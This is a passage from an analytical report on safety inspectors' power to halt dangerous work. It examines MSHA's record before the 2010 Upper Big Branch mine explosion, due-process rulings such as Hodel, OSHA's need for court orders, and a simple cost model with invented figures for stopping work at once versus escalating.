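Mines also have hazards that an inspector cannot judge on the spot. Breathing silica dust can cause incurable lung disease, usually after years of exposure. An inspector can see that a section is dusty, but a laboratory normally has to analyse a filter to measure how much silica the miners were breathing. An inspector can also measure the airflow at the coal face quickly, but an engineer has to work out whether the whole ventilation system will still be adequate once the mine has advanced another half mile.

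US mining law gives inspectors less freedom with these hazards. An underground coal operator must draw up a ventilation plan, an MSHA district manager decides whether to approve it, and the inspector checks that the mine follows it. If samples show too much dust, section 104(f) of the Mine Act provides for a citation with a deadline, and the operator takes more samples in the meantime. If the dust is still excessive at the deadline, a withdrawal order follows.

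MSHA thus acts immediately on dangers that one person can confirm and more slowly on many that need analysis, though it is one agency with one statute. This is some of the best evidence that the hazard matters. By the same reasoning, the NRC would act slowly on cracked nozzles, as it did, but would let its inspectors act at once on dangers they can plainly see.

An inspector can sometimes order a quick stop even when the hazard needs analysis. At the M-Class mine, the inspector closed the area first and then tested the air for carbon monoxide. A reactor in cold shutdown would take far longer to restart, so stopping one just to check something is much less attractive.

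### What the hazard leaves unexplained

Many dangers at nuclear plants are easy to see. A repair crew might be about to enter a room with too little oxygen, or working beneath a badly secured load. British and Canadian nuclear inspectors can stop such a job on the spot, but an NRC resident inspector cannot. The reactor would usually keep running if the job stopped, so neither decay heat nor the grid is a reason to deny inspectors this authority.

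The way Congress divided up workplace safety explains this gap better. Ordinary hazards in most US workplaces fall under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which, like MSHA, is part of the Labor Department. An OSHA inspector who finds someone working beside an unguarded drop cannot order that person away. If the employer refuses to act, the department has to ask a federal court for an order. A mine inspector who finds the same drop at a quarry can clear the area herself. The drop is just as dangerous in both places, and in Britain section 22 would cover both.

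The hazard mostly explains why a nuclear plant's resident inspectors cannot stop a reactor over a fault that needs analysis, but it barely explains why they cannot stop a dangerous job elsewhere on the site.

Peach Bottom falls between the two, because the danger was obvious but removing it meant shutting down a whole reactor. In 1980 the NRC worried that operators might defer to an inspector in the control room. That worry is fair, but it does not come from the physics of reactors, and Canada has not treated it as decisive. CNSC staff told the Commission at the 2021 hearing that licensees are responsible for safety, but Canadian inspectors still have the power to give them orders.

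## Upper Big Branch: many inspections, many orders, 29 deaths

Federal inspectors could halt work on the spot at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, and they often did. On April 5, 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners in the worst US coal mine disaster in nearly 40 years. Massey Energy owned the mine, where about 200 people worked, and ran it through a subsidiary.

### How the explosion spread

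The explosion began at the longwall, where a machine called a shearer cuts a long face of coal with rotating drums. Air flowing toward the far end of the face, the tailgate, carried gas and dust away through a tunnel there. *Report of Investigation Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, MSHA's account of the accident by Page, Watkins and colleagues, describes a chain of three events.

Shortly before 3 p.m. the shearer was near the tailgate, cutting sandstone as well as coal. Two of its bits had worn flat, and seven of its water-spray nozzles were missing. A blunt bit can leave a smear of very hot metal on rock, and the sprays are meant to cool the smear and push gas away from it. Basic maintenance was the safeguard that failed at this stage, and a hot smear probably lit a small amount of methane. Someone switched the shearer off by remote control, and the miners nearby started to leave.

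About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of methane in the tailgate. The gas had probably risen through cracks in the floor, and it had built up because a roof fall was restricting the airflow that should have swept it away. The roof had fallen because it was poorly supported. Massey's approved plan required two rows of extra supports in that tunnel, but the company had installed only one.

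This methane explosion was small. The investigators estimated that the pocket held about 300 cubic feet of methane, enough to make 3,000 cubic feet of explosive mixture at a concentration of 10 percent. The flame from such an explosion usually fills about five times the volume of the mixture, here 15,000 cubic feet, or about 140 feet of tunnel. By itself, the flame would have burned out in about half a second.

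But the blast threw coal dust into the air and ignited it. The flame travelled through about 31 million cubic feet of the mine, and the explosion killed men up to 5,000 feet from where it started. Rock dust should have stopped the explosion from spreading, but 90.5 percent of the 1,353 dust samples investigators took in the affected area contained too little incombustible material. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had spread rock dust in the tailgate tunnel while the longwall was operating.

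Massey instead blamed a sudden, massive inflow of natural gas through the mine floor, which would have made the disaster largely an act of nature. The floor probably did release gas, and more methane was leaving the mine after the explosion than before it. But Page and colleagues calculated that gas alone could have produced so much flame only if an explosive mixture had filled nearly 52,000 feet of tunnel. The resulting pressures could have been far higher than the damage indicated. The flame also did not cross the longwall face, where a large inflow should have left gas to burn. Two hours after the explosion, detectors that two company officials carried near the longwall recorded at most 0.3 percent methane.

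MSHA had an interest in blaming the operator, but *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), a report for West Virginia's governor, also concluded that coal dust had carried the explosion through the mine. Massey's theory fits the physical evidence much less well.

### The inspectors' record

An internal review by MSHA (2012) covered the 18 months from October 1, 2008, to the explosion. In that time the agency made six regular inspections of the mine, 46 spot inspections because of its methane, and five other inspections and investigations. Its staff spent 2,682 hours there. Each regular inspection lasted most of a quarter, with inspectors at the mine on 26 to 47 days.

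From February 28 to April 5, 2010, MSHA recorded 29 inspection days. It counted each inspector's day separately, so four people working in different parts of the mine on March 9 counted as four days. On 16 of those inspection days, inspectors were in areas that the explosion later reached. One inspector was underground on April 5, about four miles from the longwall, and left before that day's explosion.

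The number of citations and orders rose sharply in 2009. These figures from MSHA leave out any that it later vacated:

| Action | 2008 | 2009 | 2010, to April 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citations | 189 | 460 | 117 |
| Unwarrantable-failure citations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unwarrantable-failure orders | 4 | 49 | 6 |
| Orders for failure to fix a violation in time | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Orders removing untrained miners | 1 | 1 | 0 |
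| Imminent-danger orders | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Orders after an accident | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 197 | 517 | 124 |

Upper Big Branch's unwarrantable-failure orders, which inspectors issue when an operator's conduct is worse than ordinary negligence, add up to 59. A Justice Department table gives the same total for January 1, 2008, to April 9, 2010. It compares Upper Big Branch, which produced about 2 million tons of coal, with 31 mines that each produced more than 5 million tons in that period. Those 31 mines received 68 such orders in total, and none received more than eight.

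That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the table includes only large mines with fewer than ten orders and so omits any with a similar record. MSHA's comparison is better. Between October 2009 and March 2010, its inspectors found 1.38 unwarrantable failures for every 100 hours they spent at Upper Big Branch, compared with 0.15 at all other active longwall mines.

### How much the orders stopped

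The best-documented order came less than a month before the explosion. On March 9, 2010, MSHA sent people into all three working sections in the northern part of the mine simultaneously because of repeated ventilation violations. One specialist found that the company had built a solid wall in the longwall's tailgate in place of a regulator, an adjustable opening that controls airflow. The wall kept fresh air out of the tailgate and sent it to other sections. The specialist issued an unwarrantable-failure order, and the longwall stopped.

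The longwall stayed idle from the day shift on March 9 through the day shift on March 11. That day the company submitted a change to its ventilation plan and MSHA approved it, allowing the longwall to restart 25 days before the explosion.

MSHA had stopped the right machine over a serious airflow problem in the tunnel where the explosion would begin. But the order ended once the company had dealt with the airflow. It did not require anyone to add the missing roof supports or make the coal dust safe, because MSHA had not cited the company for either problem there.

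Orders that followed roof falls lasted a little longer. One in September 2008 ended after about a day. Another, for a fall that November, lasted five days, as did one a year later for a fall in a tunnel beside the longwall.

None of this did much to hold back production. The mine produced about 364,000 tons of coal in 2008 and 1.23 million in 2009, when inspectors issued 49 unwarrantable-failure orders. Orders presumably rose partly because there was more mining and inspectors spent more hours watching it. Still, the company had little reason to fear the orders if it could triple its output while receiving nearly one a week.

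### Why inspectors missed the danger

Massey worked hard to keep inspectors from seeing the mine's normal conditions. Miners testified that staff on the surface routinely and illegally warned them when an inspector arrived. Dispatchers said managers had told them to pass on the warning or face consequences. The warnings gave crews time to fix or hide hazards, and the company sometimes changed the ventilation in the areas the inspector planned to visit.

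The company also kept two sets of records. The law requires an examination book, open to inspectors and miners, that lists every hazard the mine's own examiners find. Massey recorded some hazards, including the removal of water sprays from the shearer, only in its internal production and maintenance reports. It also left injuries out of its reports to MSHA, and an audit showed that the mine's injury rate for 2009 was 76 percent higher than the company had reported.

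Miners could have told inspectors about all this, but MSHA received no safety complaint about underground conditions at the mine in roughly four years. The miners had reason to keep quiet. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, the president of Massey's subsidiary reportedly threatened to get rid of the whole crew.

This deception explains a lot, but not why inspectors overlooked the coal dust and the missing roof supports. With half an hour's warning, a crew might hang a curtain, but it could not install a long row of supports or clean up months of accumulated dust. Even the official examination books had hundreds of entries from the last four months showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected, and inspectors made poor use of them.

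MSHA staff inspected the tailgate tunnel four times after the agency approved the plan for extra supports in December 2009. According to MSHA, none cited the company for the missing row of supports. Inspectors also visited the tailgate during spot inspections in January, February and March 2010, and none identified the dangerous coal dust there. They were unfamiliar with the practice of continuously applying rock dust at that end of a longwall.

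Inspectors followed an outdated sampling procedure, so they took no dust samples in several newly mined areas. In older parts of the mine they judged the rock dust by eye, as MSHA instructed, although studies had shown this was unreliable. They also failed to return to places that had earlier been too wet to sample.

None of the six regular inspections covered the entire mine, although the Mine Act requires it. Early in the period, inspectors missed miles of tunnels, including a 1.5-mile airway left out of two inspections in a row. By the last inspection, the largest gap was about 1,000 feet long, but the explosion passed through some of the gaps. Inspecting the whole mine would have helped only if the inspectors had recognised what they saw, which they had failed to do in the tailgate.

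Many of the inspectors were new to the job. MSHA lost experienced staff before 2006 and hired replacements after a series of disasters that year. The leaders of the six regular inspections had worked for MSHA for 13 to 52 months, including training, which takes about two years. Inspectors with little experience of longwalls made six of the eight spot inspections of the longwall and its ventilation. On the longwall section, inspectors wrote 65 percent fewer citations and orders per spot inspection than on the mine's other sections. Trainees without the legal authority to inspect did some of the work on their own, including checks of longwall equipment on March 15.

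MSHA also lost track of a hazard it had already identified at the mine. In 2004 its technical staff investigated a burst of methane from the mine floor and recommended precautions. The district had a succession of temporary managers around that time, and nobody made the company add the precautions to its ventilation plan. By 2009 the officials who knew about the burst had moved on. The specialists reviewing a new ventilation plan did not know about the hazard, and their files did not include the 2004 reports.

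### The inspectors had enough authority

The law already let inspectors deal with the dust and the roof supports once they had found the problem. In the last five weeks they wrote seven citations for combustible material the company had not cleaned up, five of them along conveyor belts. When the company failed to clear one of these accumulations, beside the longwall's belt, by the deadline, an inspector issued a withdrawal order. An inspector who recognised the dust in the tailgate could have done the same. If she had judged that managers knowingly left it there, she could have ordered people out without first setting a deadline, because the mine was already on probation for unwarrantable failures.

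Inspectors had no simple way to treat the mine as a single, failing operation. Each order covered the area affected by one violation and ended when the company fixed it. A pattern-of-violations notice would have come closest, but it depended on a national MSHA screening process that the inspectors at the mine did not control.

### Stronger measures that MSHA did not use

The screening identified Upper Big Branch once, in December 2007, when MSHA warned the company that the mine had a potential pattern of violations. Its rate of significant and substantial violations was 11.6 per 100 inspection hours, against 6.19 for all underground coal mines. To avoid a formal notice, the company had to cut its rate by 30 percent in the first three months of 2008. It cut the rate by 51 percent and avoided the notice, but within two years the mine was among the worst in the country.

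MSHA's next chance to list the mine was a screening that covered the two years to August 31, 2009. A computer program error left out eight citations, and the mine did not make the list. MSHA discovered the error a week after the explosion. If the citations had been included, MSHA would have listed the mine unless officials had found mitigating circumstances.

Without this error, the mine would probably have received only another warning and another few months to improve, and the company had already shown that it could manage that. The threat of a formal notice might still have made it clean up, at least for a while. The larger failure was that, more than 30 years after Congress passed the pattern provision, no mine had ever been subject to its full effect.

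MSHA neglected other enforcement measures too. Eight of the orders, all for breaking the ventilation plan, met its criteria for review as "flagrant" violations, which carried fines of up to $220,000 each, but the district never sent them to headquarters. The district also skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules, because it was short of staff. These investigations might have worried managers more than fines that the company would pay.

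It is less clear that more frequent visits would have helped. On April 2, MSHA decided to make spot inspections every five days instead of every ten because it believed the mine was releasing more than a million cubic feet of methane a day. The internal review later found that inspectors had overestimated the airflow and that the true figure was about 885,000 cubic feet, too low to require the change. MSHA staff had also been in the tailgate on March 9, 10 and 11 and had not recognised the dust.

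### Was there an imminent danger?

Inspectors issued one imminent-danger order at the mine in late 2009 and none in 2010. In the final weeks there was probably too little methane to justify another. The company's records from the shifts before the explosion showed no significant gas in the working areas, although its examiners had not checked the longwall's tailgate for weeks. Readings from the methane monitors on the shearer and at the tailgate end of the face stayed below 2 percent, the level at which the monitors would have cut the power. The gas that exploded may have accumulated only that day, in which case an inspector who visited the longwall on March 23 could not have measured it.

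The shearer's condition on April 5 is also weak evidence of what an inspector would have found in March, because bits can wear out and sprays can fail within a short time.

Coal dust makes a much better case for halting work on the spot. It had been building up for weeks or months, and making it safe would have taken time. Meanwhile, the shearer was working in a mine with a history of methane bursts. Friction ignites gas on American longwalls about 14 times a year on average, according to the Independent Panel (2012), four experts appointed by the head of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to assess MSHA's review. At Upper Big Branch, if an ignition grew into even a small explosion, it could set off the dust.

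Massey could have argued that, with 14 ignitions a year across the industry, one was unlikely at any particular mine on any given day. The review commission requires a reasonable potential for harm "within a short period of time", and it threw out the order against the scoops at Cottonwood because that requirement wasn't met. An order over widespread, untreated dust at a working longwall would have had only a fair chance of being upheld.

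The inspector would also have needed evidence of the dust. A laboratory has to analyse samples to establish how much rock dust they contain, and MSHA had not collected samples in many of the places that mattered. With that evidence, an inspector could have used the orders for violations instead, without having to prove that an explosion was imminent.

### How much blame MSHA deserved

MSHA's internal review found no evidence that its staff's actions had caused the explosion. George Fesak, who led the review, made the broader claim in the Department of Labor's *MSHA internal review team releases report on agency's actions prior to UBB* that there was "no evidence linking the actions of MSHA employees to this tragedy".

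The Independent Panel agreed that Massey had caused the explosion, but thought timely enforcement would have made it less likely and possibly prevented it. The panel concluded that inspectors could not have prevented the first ignition, since they could not check the shearer on every shift, but that they could have reduced the risk of the roof fall by noticing the missing supports on any of their four visits. It also concluded that if inspectors had acted on the dust in the preceding months, either the company would have made the dust safe or MSHA would have idled the mine.

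The panel is more convincing than Fesak, whose own team had documented the missed supports and dust. Massey can be responsible for the explosion even if MSHA missed good opportunities to prevent it. The panel was perhaps too confident about the dust, since Massey might have cleaned it up for an inspector and then let it build up again, much as the company had improved just long enough to escape the pattern notice in 2008.

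MSHA's head, Joe Main, responded to the panel by again citing Massey's deception and did not address the failures the panel had listed, according to WGBH's *Report mine safety agency could have prevented deadly disaster* (2012). But the panel had deliberately focused on things Massey could not hide.

Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA, and his colleagues spread the blame more widely. They found that the company's own safety examinations had broken down, that MSHA had not used all its powers, and that West Virginia's mine safety agency had also failed to enforce the law. Eighteen company officials, including Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, invoked their right against self-incrimination, so the team could not question them.

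The Independent Panel also doubted that more training would solve the problem, noting that reviews of five earlier mine disasters had found many of the same failings. An inspector might have to check several hundred items in one inspection, which made it "a job at which few, if any, could be expected to fully succeed". The panel suggested that operators could measure more of the hazards and report the results to MSHA. That would free inspectors for harder work, but at a mine like Upper Big Branch they would also have to check that the company was not sending them the more favorable of two sets of records.

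### Impact inspections, pattern notices and prosecutions

In April 2010, MSHA began sending teams of experienced staff to mines with poor records, on visits it calls impact inspections. A team can cover more of a mine before the operator has time to hide anything. By the end of 2011, MSHA had made 387 of these inspections and found almost 7,700 violations, or about 20 per visit. These figures don't measure whether the mines became safer. MSHA also raised the minimum share of incombustible material in mine dust to 80 percent throughout a coal mine.

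In April 2011 MSHA issued pattern-of-violations notices to two coal operations, the first to face the full sanction. It reported that the mines it had warned in 2010 about a potential pattern had since greatly reduced their violations and injuries. Those results are encouraging, but Upper Big Branch had also improved after its warning.

The 2013 rule on patterns of violations dealt with this weakness by dropping the preliminary warning. MSHA used the rule that October to issue a pattern notice to the Brody No. 1 mine in West Virginia, and the review commission upheld the rule in 2014.

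Prosecutors first pursued the people who had deceived inspectors. In October 2011 a federal court convicted Hughie Elbert Stover, the mine's former head of security, of lying to MSHA about advance notice of inspections. He had claimed that company policy forbade guards to give it, though he himself had told them to. In February 2012, prosecutors charged Gary May, a former superintendent, with conspiring to warn of inspections, falsify examination records and alter the ventilation before inspectors could see it. He pleaded guilty and went to prison.

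West Virginia's mine safety agency wanted those who ran the mine held accountable "regardless of their title", according to Mining Monthly's *WV officials release final UBB report*. In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of more serious charges. The conspiracy was a misdemeanour, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence, one year in prison.

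## Acting first and hearing later: law, errors and costs

In March 2010 an inspector idled the longwall at Upper Big Branch for about two days without a judge first hearing Massey's side. The US Constitution bars the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which ordinarily means some kind of hearing beforehand. A stopped mine loses money immediately, so operators have argued that an order issued without a prior hearing is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in a 1981 case about strip mines.

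### Stopping a strip mine

The case arose under a 1977 law on surface coal mining, which is separate from the Mine Act. The Secretary of the Interior must order all or part of a mine to stop at once if a federal inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens significant, imminent harm to land, air or water. Congress was thinking mainly of disasters like the one at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam holding back coal waste collapsed in 1972. The flood killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless.

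Trial judges disagreed about whether these orders were lawful. One court that found them lawful, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, stressed in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980) that the government was not seizing anyone's property, only telling operators to stop a dangerous activity.

A federal court in Virginia disagreed, holding that letting inspectors stop a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing denied the operator due process, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. It also thought the criteria for stopping a mine were too subjective. One company had suffered significant losses, and reviewers had later overturned three of the stop orders against it. The judge barred the Secretary from issuing more immediate stop orders until Congress dealt with the problem.

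The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). The justices accepted that an owner is normally entitled to a hearing first, but held that these orders fell within the exception for emergencies made by a long line of earlier cases. They reasoned that protecting public health and safety is a paramount interest and that the danger calls for swift action.

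The Court also relied on the law's safeguards, starting with its definition of the danger. An inspector had to find a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine's permit area before anyone could fix it. The definition's test was whether a rational person would accept the danger for as long as the repair would take. The justices thought this definition was more specific than the standards for other emergency powers that courts had upheld, such as a power to act against anyone "unsafe or unfit" to manage a savings and loan association.

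The other safeguards came after the order. An operator could ask the Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. If the Secretary refused, the operator could go to court. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at the mine or close enough to visit it. The operator could also have a full hearing and challenge the result in court.

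The justices thought the three overturned orders showed that the review procedure worked. Mistakes occur in any programme, and the constitutional question was whether the procedure as a whole could treat operators fairly. The Court left room for a different answer if an agency's record showed a pattern of abuse, but three orders were far too few to establish one. This is reasonable as constitutional law, but it offers less comfort to the company, which may win its appeal without recovering the money it lost.

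The Virginia judge had also wanted the Secretary to answer requests for relief within 24 hours. The Supreme Court restored the five-day limit, reasoning that five days was only a maximum, that no company had shown that the wait harmed it, and that nobody had offered evidence that the agency could work faster.

An imminent-danger order under the Mine Act lacks some of these safeguards, since it has no expiry date and nobody can suspend it during a challenge. But it covers only threats to people, which are a stronger reason to act quickly than damage to a stream. *Hodel* therefore strongly supports such orders.

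### The older food cases

The emergency exception goes back at least to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), which concerned a city ordinance covering anyone in charge of a cold store, market stall or similar place holding perishable food. According to LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*, the Court held that officials may seize and destroy unwholesome food without first giving the owner notice or a hearing. The owner can sue afterwards, and the officials' finding, made without hearing the owner, does not affect that right.

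In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Court conceded that officials might abuse such discretion but held that they did not need a judge's approval before using it. "Where only property rights are concerned", it was enough for the owner to get a hearing at some stage.

Stopping a machine is milder than destroying food, because the machine can be restarted. But the owner of the food could sue over his loss, whereas a mine operator who gets an imminent-danger order overturned does not recover the lost production.

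### OSHA has to ask a judge

If the Constitution allows inspectors to halt operations before a hearing, Congress can decide which inspectors have that power. Congress gave it to mine inspectors but withheld it from OSHA, which regulates safety in most other private workplaces.

The two agencies define imminent danger similarly. But under *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, section 13 of OSHA's governing Act, a danger is imminent if it could cause harm before the agency's ordinary enforcement could end it, rather than before a repair could. Enforcement can take much longer than a repair, so OSHA's definition is arguably broader.

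Suppose an OSHA inspector finds two workers in a deep trench whose walls are starting to give way. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the case goes through these steps:

1. The inspector tells the employer about the danger and asks it to get the workers out. If it does so promptly and gives satisfactory assurance that they will stay out until the trench is safe, OSHA does not go to court, though it can still issue a citation.
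2. If the employer refuses, the inspector consults the area director, who runs the local office, and asks permission to post a notice of an alleged imminent danger.
3. The area director contacts the regional administrator, and they decide whether to bring in the Labor Department's regional lawyers.
4. The inspector tells the workers about the notice, their right to refuse to work in the trench, and their protection against retaliation.
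5. If the officials and lawyers think the case warrants it, they ask a federal district court for a temporary restraining order. An order that the judge issues without notice to the employer can last no more than five days.

The notice does not require anyone to leave the trench. OSHA's manual states that the agency has no authority to close a worksite or order workers out of the danger area. A judge can do both, and can exempt people who need to remove the danger or shut down a continuous process safely.

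Under OSHA's law, an employer who contests a citation for an ordinary hazard generally does not have to fix the hazard until the case is over. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990) reported that employers contested 3,372 inspections in fiscal year 1989, up from 1,066 five years earlier. GAO suggested making employers fix hazards while a case is pending, but acknowledged that some would then pay for repairs that later proved unnecessary.

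### How long the court route takes

Nobody seems to know how long OSHA usually takes to get a court order. One regional official told GAO that OSHA could usually get an injunction within 24 hours, but OSHA had no data to confirm this. Inspectors said that employers generally removed imminent dangers quickly, but that workers had been hurt while OSHA was still trying to get a danger removed. Four years later, GAO reported in *Occupational Safety and Health* that it still could not find a source showing how often inspectors encountered imminent dangers or how fast courts acted.

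A court that acted within a day would be quick, but a trench can collapse in seconds. The court has an easier job if the employer cooperates. In *Department of Labor v. Nu-Way Products Company Inc* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, the section 13 injunction against a pool and spa company was an agreed order.

A complaint can also wait a long time before anyone considers going to court. The workers in the Third Circuit case *Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (2023) told OSHA on May 19, 2020, that Covid-19 put them in imminent danger at the Maid-Rite meatpacking plant in Dunmore, Pennsylvania. They alleged that the company made them work shoulder to shoulder on the production line. OSHA's current manual calls for an inspection no later than the day after a report of imminent danger. In this case, the agency classed the complaint as "non-formal" and began by exchanging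 documents with the company.

OSHA inspected the plant on July 9, 51 days after the complaint. It had warned Maid-Rite the day before, saying this was necessary to protect OSHA staff from the virus. It found no imminent danger and later closed the case without a citation.

Workers can sue if the Secretary of Labor "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to seek a court order against an imminent danger. The Maid-Rite workers sued on July 22, 2020. The trial judge dismissed their case because no inspector had recommended going to court, so there was no decision by the Secretary to review. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2023 for a different reason, holding that the right to sue lasts only until OSHA finishes its own enforcement case. OSHA had finished its Maid-Rite case while the lawsuit was pending.

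The delay at Maid-Rite occurred mostly because inspectors were not at the plant. An inspector with the power to halt operations on the spot would not have closed it, since the inspection found no imminent danger. An earlier, unannounced inspection might have found different conditions, because the workers believed that advance notice gave Maid-Rite time to make the plant look better than it was.

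### States that let inspectors decide

Some states run their own workplace safety programmes with OSHA's approval, and several give their inspectors more power than OSHA has. In 1994, GAO found that ten of 21 such programmes could shut down dangerous work without going to court. The inspector could act alone in seven, while Michigan, Nevada and Vermont required a superior's approval. An official in Alaska said employers often fixed a serious hazard immediately because they knew the inspector could stop the job.

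GAO also gave a rare count of how often inspectors use the power. In fiscal year 1988, MSHA used it for imminent dangers about 1,200 times in 97,217 inspections, or 1.2 percent. California's inspectors used theirs 72 times in about 18,600 inspections the year before, or 0.4 percent. GAO saw little evidence in this experience that OSHA's inspectors would abuse such a power. Inspectors used the power sparingly, but judging whether the stops were justified would require knowing how many were later overturned on review, and why.

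Almost 80 percent of OSHA's inspectors told GAO that they should have the power to shut down work in cases of imminent danger. They know the job well, but most people would say yes if asked whether they need more authority.

Congress considered a reform bill in the early 1990s that would have added large penalties for employers who refused to remove an imminent danger. OSHA would still have had to seek a court order, according to GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992). GAO later recommended that the Labor Department assess whether OSHA needed greater authority, and eventually recorded that recommendation as implemented, but OSHA's inspectors still cannot order anyone out of a trench.

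### When is it worth stopping at once?

An inspector who suspects a danger can stop the work now or escalate the finding while the work continues. A simple model can compare these choices.

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and r the chance per hour that a real danger causes an accident. The accident would cost L, and escalation takes D hours. If the danger is real, stopping now avoids an expected loss of r·D·L. Stopping now also idles the operation D hours sooner, which costs c an hour.

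If the danger is not real, stopping now produces a false stop, which lasts T hours and costs c·T. Superiors would have made some of the same mistakes, so the model counts only the share q of false stops that escalation would have prevented. Stopping now is the better choice when

p·r·D·L > p·c·D + (1−p)·q·c·T

The left side is the expected harm that the inspector avoids by not waiting, and the right side is the expected extra cost.

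The numbers in the two cases below are invented. In both, the danger has a 50 percent chance of being real (p = 0.5), escalation takes six hours, a stop costs $50,000 an hour, and escalation would prevent 80 percent of false stops (q = 0.8).

| | Gas in a mine | Doubtful pump at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident per hour if the danger is real (r) | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Loss from an accident (L) | $100 million | $10 billion |
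| Length of a false stop (T) | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Expected harm avoided by stopping now | $3 million | $30,000 |
| Expected extra cost of stopping now | $390,000 | $1.11 million |

In the mine, the harm avoided is 0.5 × 0.01 × 6 × $100 million, or $3 million. The extra cost is $150,000 for stopping six hours sooner if the danger is real, plus $240,000 for false stops, so the inspector should clear the section at once. At the reactor, an accident would be 100 times as costly but is 10,000 times less likely in any given hour, so she should phone first.

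The conclusion that the mine inspector should act alone would change if a superior could answer within about half an hour and still catch mistakes just as well. It would also change if a false stop lasted nearly six days. Quick reversal is therefore valuable, and cases like M-Class, where MSHA held on to a compressor for 37 days, are a reason to worry.

The reactor result depends much less on false stops than it seems to. With these numbers, a real fault causes an expected loss of $10,000 an hour, while a shutdown costs $50,000 an hour, so waiting would be cheaper even if everyone knew the fault was real. The two sides would balance if the hourly chance of an accident were about 37 in a million instead of one in a million. A control room full of sleeping operators might raise the risk that much, but an inspector has no instrument to measure the increase. The model is most sensitive to the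 hourly chance of an accident, which is also the number she is least able to estimate.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that superiors always stop the work eventually if the danger is real. NRC headquarters did not do so promptly at Davis-Besse. If superiors in the mine case wrongly dismissed one real danger in ten, and each of those dangers lasted another 24 hours, the expected harm from escalating would rise by $1.2 million.

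Putting a price on deaths is contentious, and the people who would die are usually not the ones who pay for a stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, as at a reactor. But the Alaskan official's experience suggests that the power can do good even when nobody uses it.

The model's largest omission is the inspector's behaviour, since it assumes she stops work whenever the calculation favours stopping. She may hold back, in which case the power achieves little. She may also use it to win an argument or to force a company to do something unrelated, which adds false stops that the model does not count. MSHA warns its inspectors against such uses, so it presumably takes that risk seriously.

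### Does inspection reduce harm?

Researchers know more about the effects of inspections than about those of stopping work. In a report that GAO summarised, Gray and Scholz studied more than 6,000 workplaces that OSHA had inspected. At workplaces with above-average injury rates, the rates fell by 22 percent in the three years after an inspection. They fell by 14 percent after inspections that began with a worker's complaint. At workplaces with below-average rates, where OSHA's policy was to check only the records, injury rates rose by 9 percent.

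Part of that pattern might have appeared without any inspectors. After a few unusually bad or good years, a workplace tends to move back toward its average. Choosing at random which workplaces to inspect avoids this problem.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) took that approach in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. They compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent relative to the comparison group. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival. This is strong evidence that inspections prevent injuries, though the 9.4 percent fall is less than half the larger fall in the earlier study.

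California's inspectors could stop dangerous work, but they probably did so very rarely in this study. The 409 inspections would have produced one or two stops at the rate GAO reported for 1987. Actual shutdowns are therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement, though the threat of one might have helped.

Federal OSHA inspectors cannot order a stop, so their inspections offer a rough comparison. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used a federal programme that had assigned some inspections at random, and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. This shows that inspectors can reduce injuries without stop-work power. The similar percentages in the two studies don't prove that the power adds nothing, because the studies cover different workplaces and count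 injuries differently.

The evidence from mines is less encouraging. In *Data Mining Mining Data* (2004), Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth examined MSHA's enforcement at underground coal mines. They ran more than 200 versions of their statistical analysis and picked the one most favourable to the agency. Even then, they concluded that enforcement was not cost-effective and that spending a quarter of the agency's enforcement budget on measures such as screening miners for heart disease would save more years of life.

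This is a serious argument against MSHA's budget but a weaker one against its inspectors' power to clear a mine. The law requires regular inspections at every underground coal mine, so the data cannot show what would happen if inspectors never came. The study also relied on injury records, and most of those injuries come from accidents much smaller than a methane explosion. An order that prevents one disaster in ten years may save many lives but barely change the injury rate in a typical quarter.

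None of these studies separates the effect of stop-work power from that of the rest of an inspection. The state programmes could provide a better test, since some let inspectors act alone, some require a superior's approval and others have to go to court. A researcher would have to account for differences in the states' industries and in how often their inspectors visit. Even then, imminent dangers may be too rare for the comparison to give a clear answer.

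### Why inspectors hold back, or go too far

An inspector who visits the same site for years can start to see it as its managers do. This is one form of regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery or even friendship. At Davis-Besse, one resident inspector said he would have relied on the company's plan to clean the reactor head, which is natural given that he saw the company's staff every day.

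Some evidence suggests that familiarity matters more generally. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and also when the audit team had less experience or training. These were private auditors with no power to halt production, so the effect on government inspectors could be larger or smaller.

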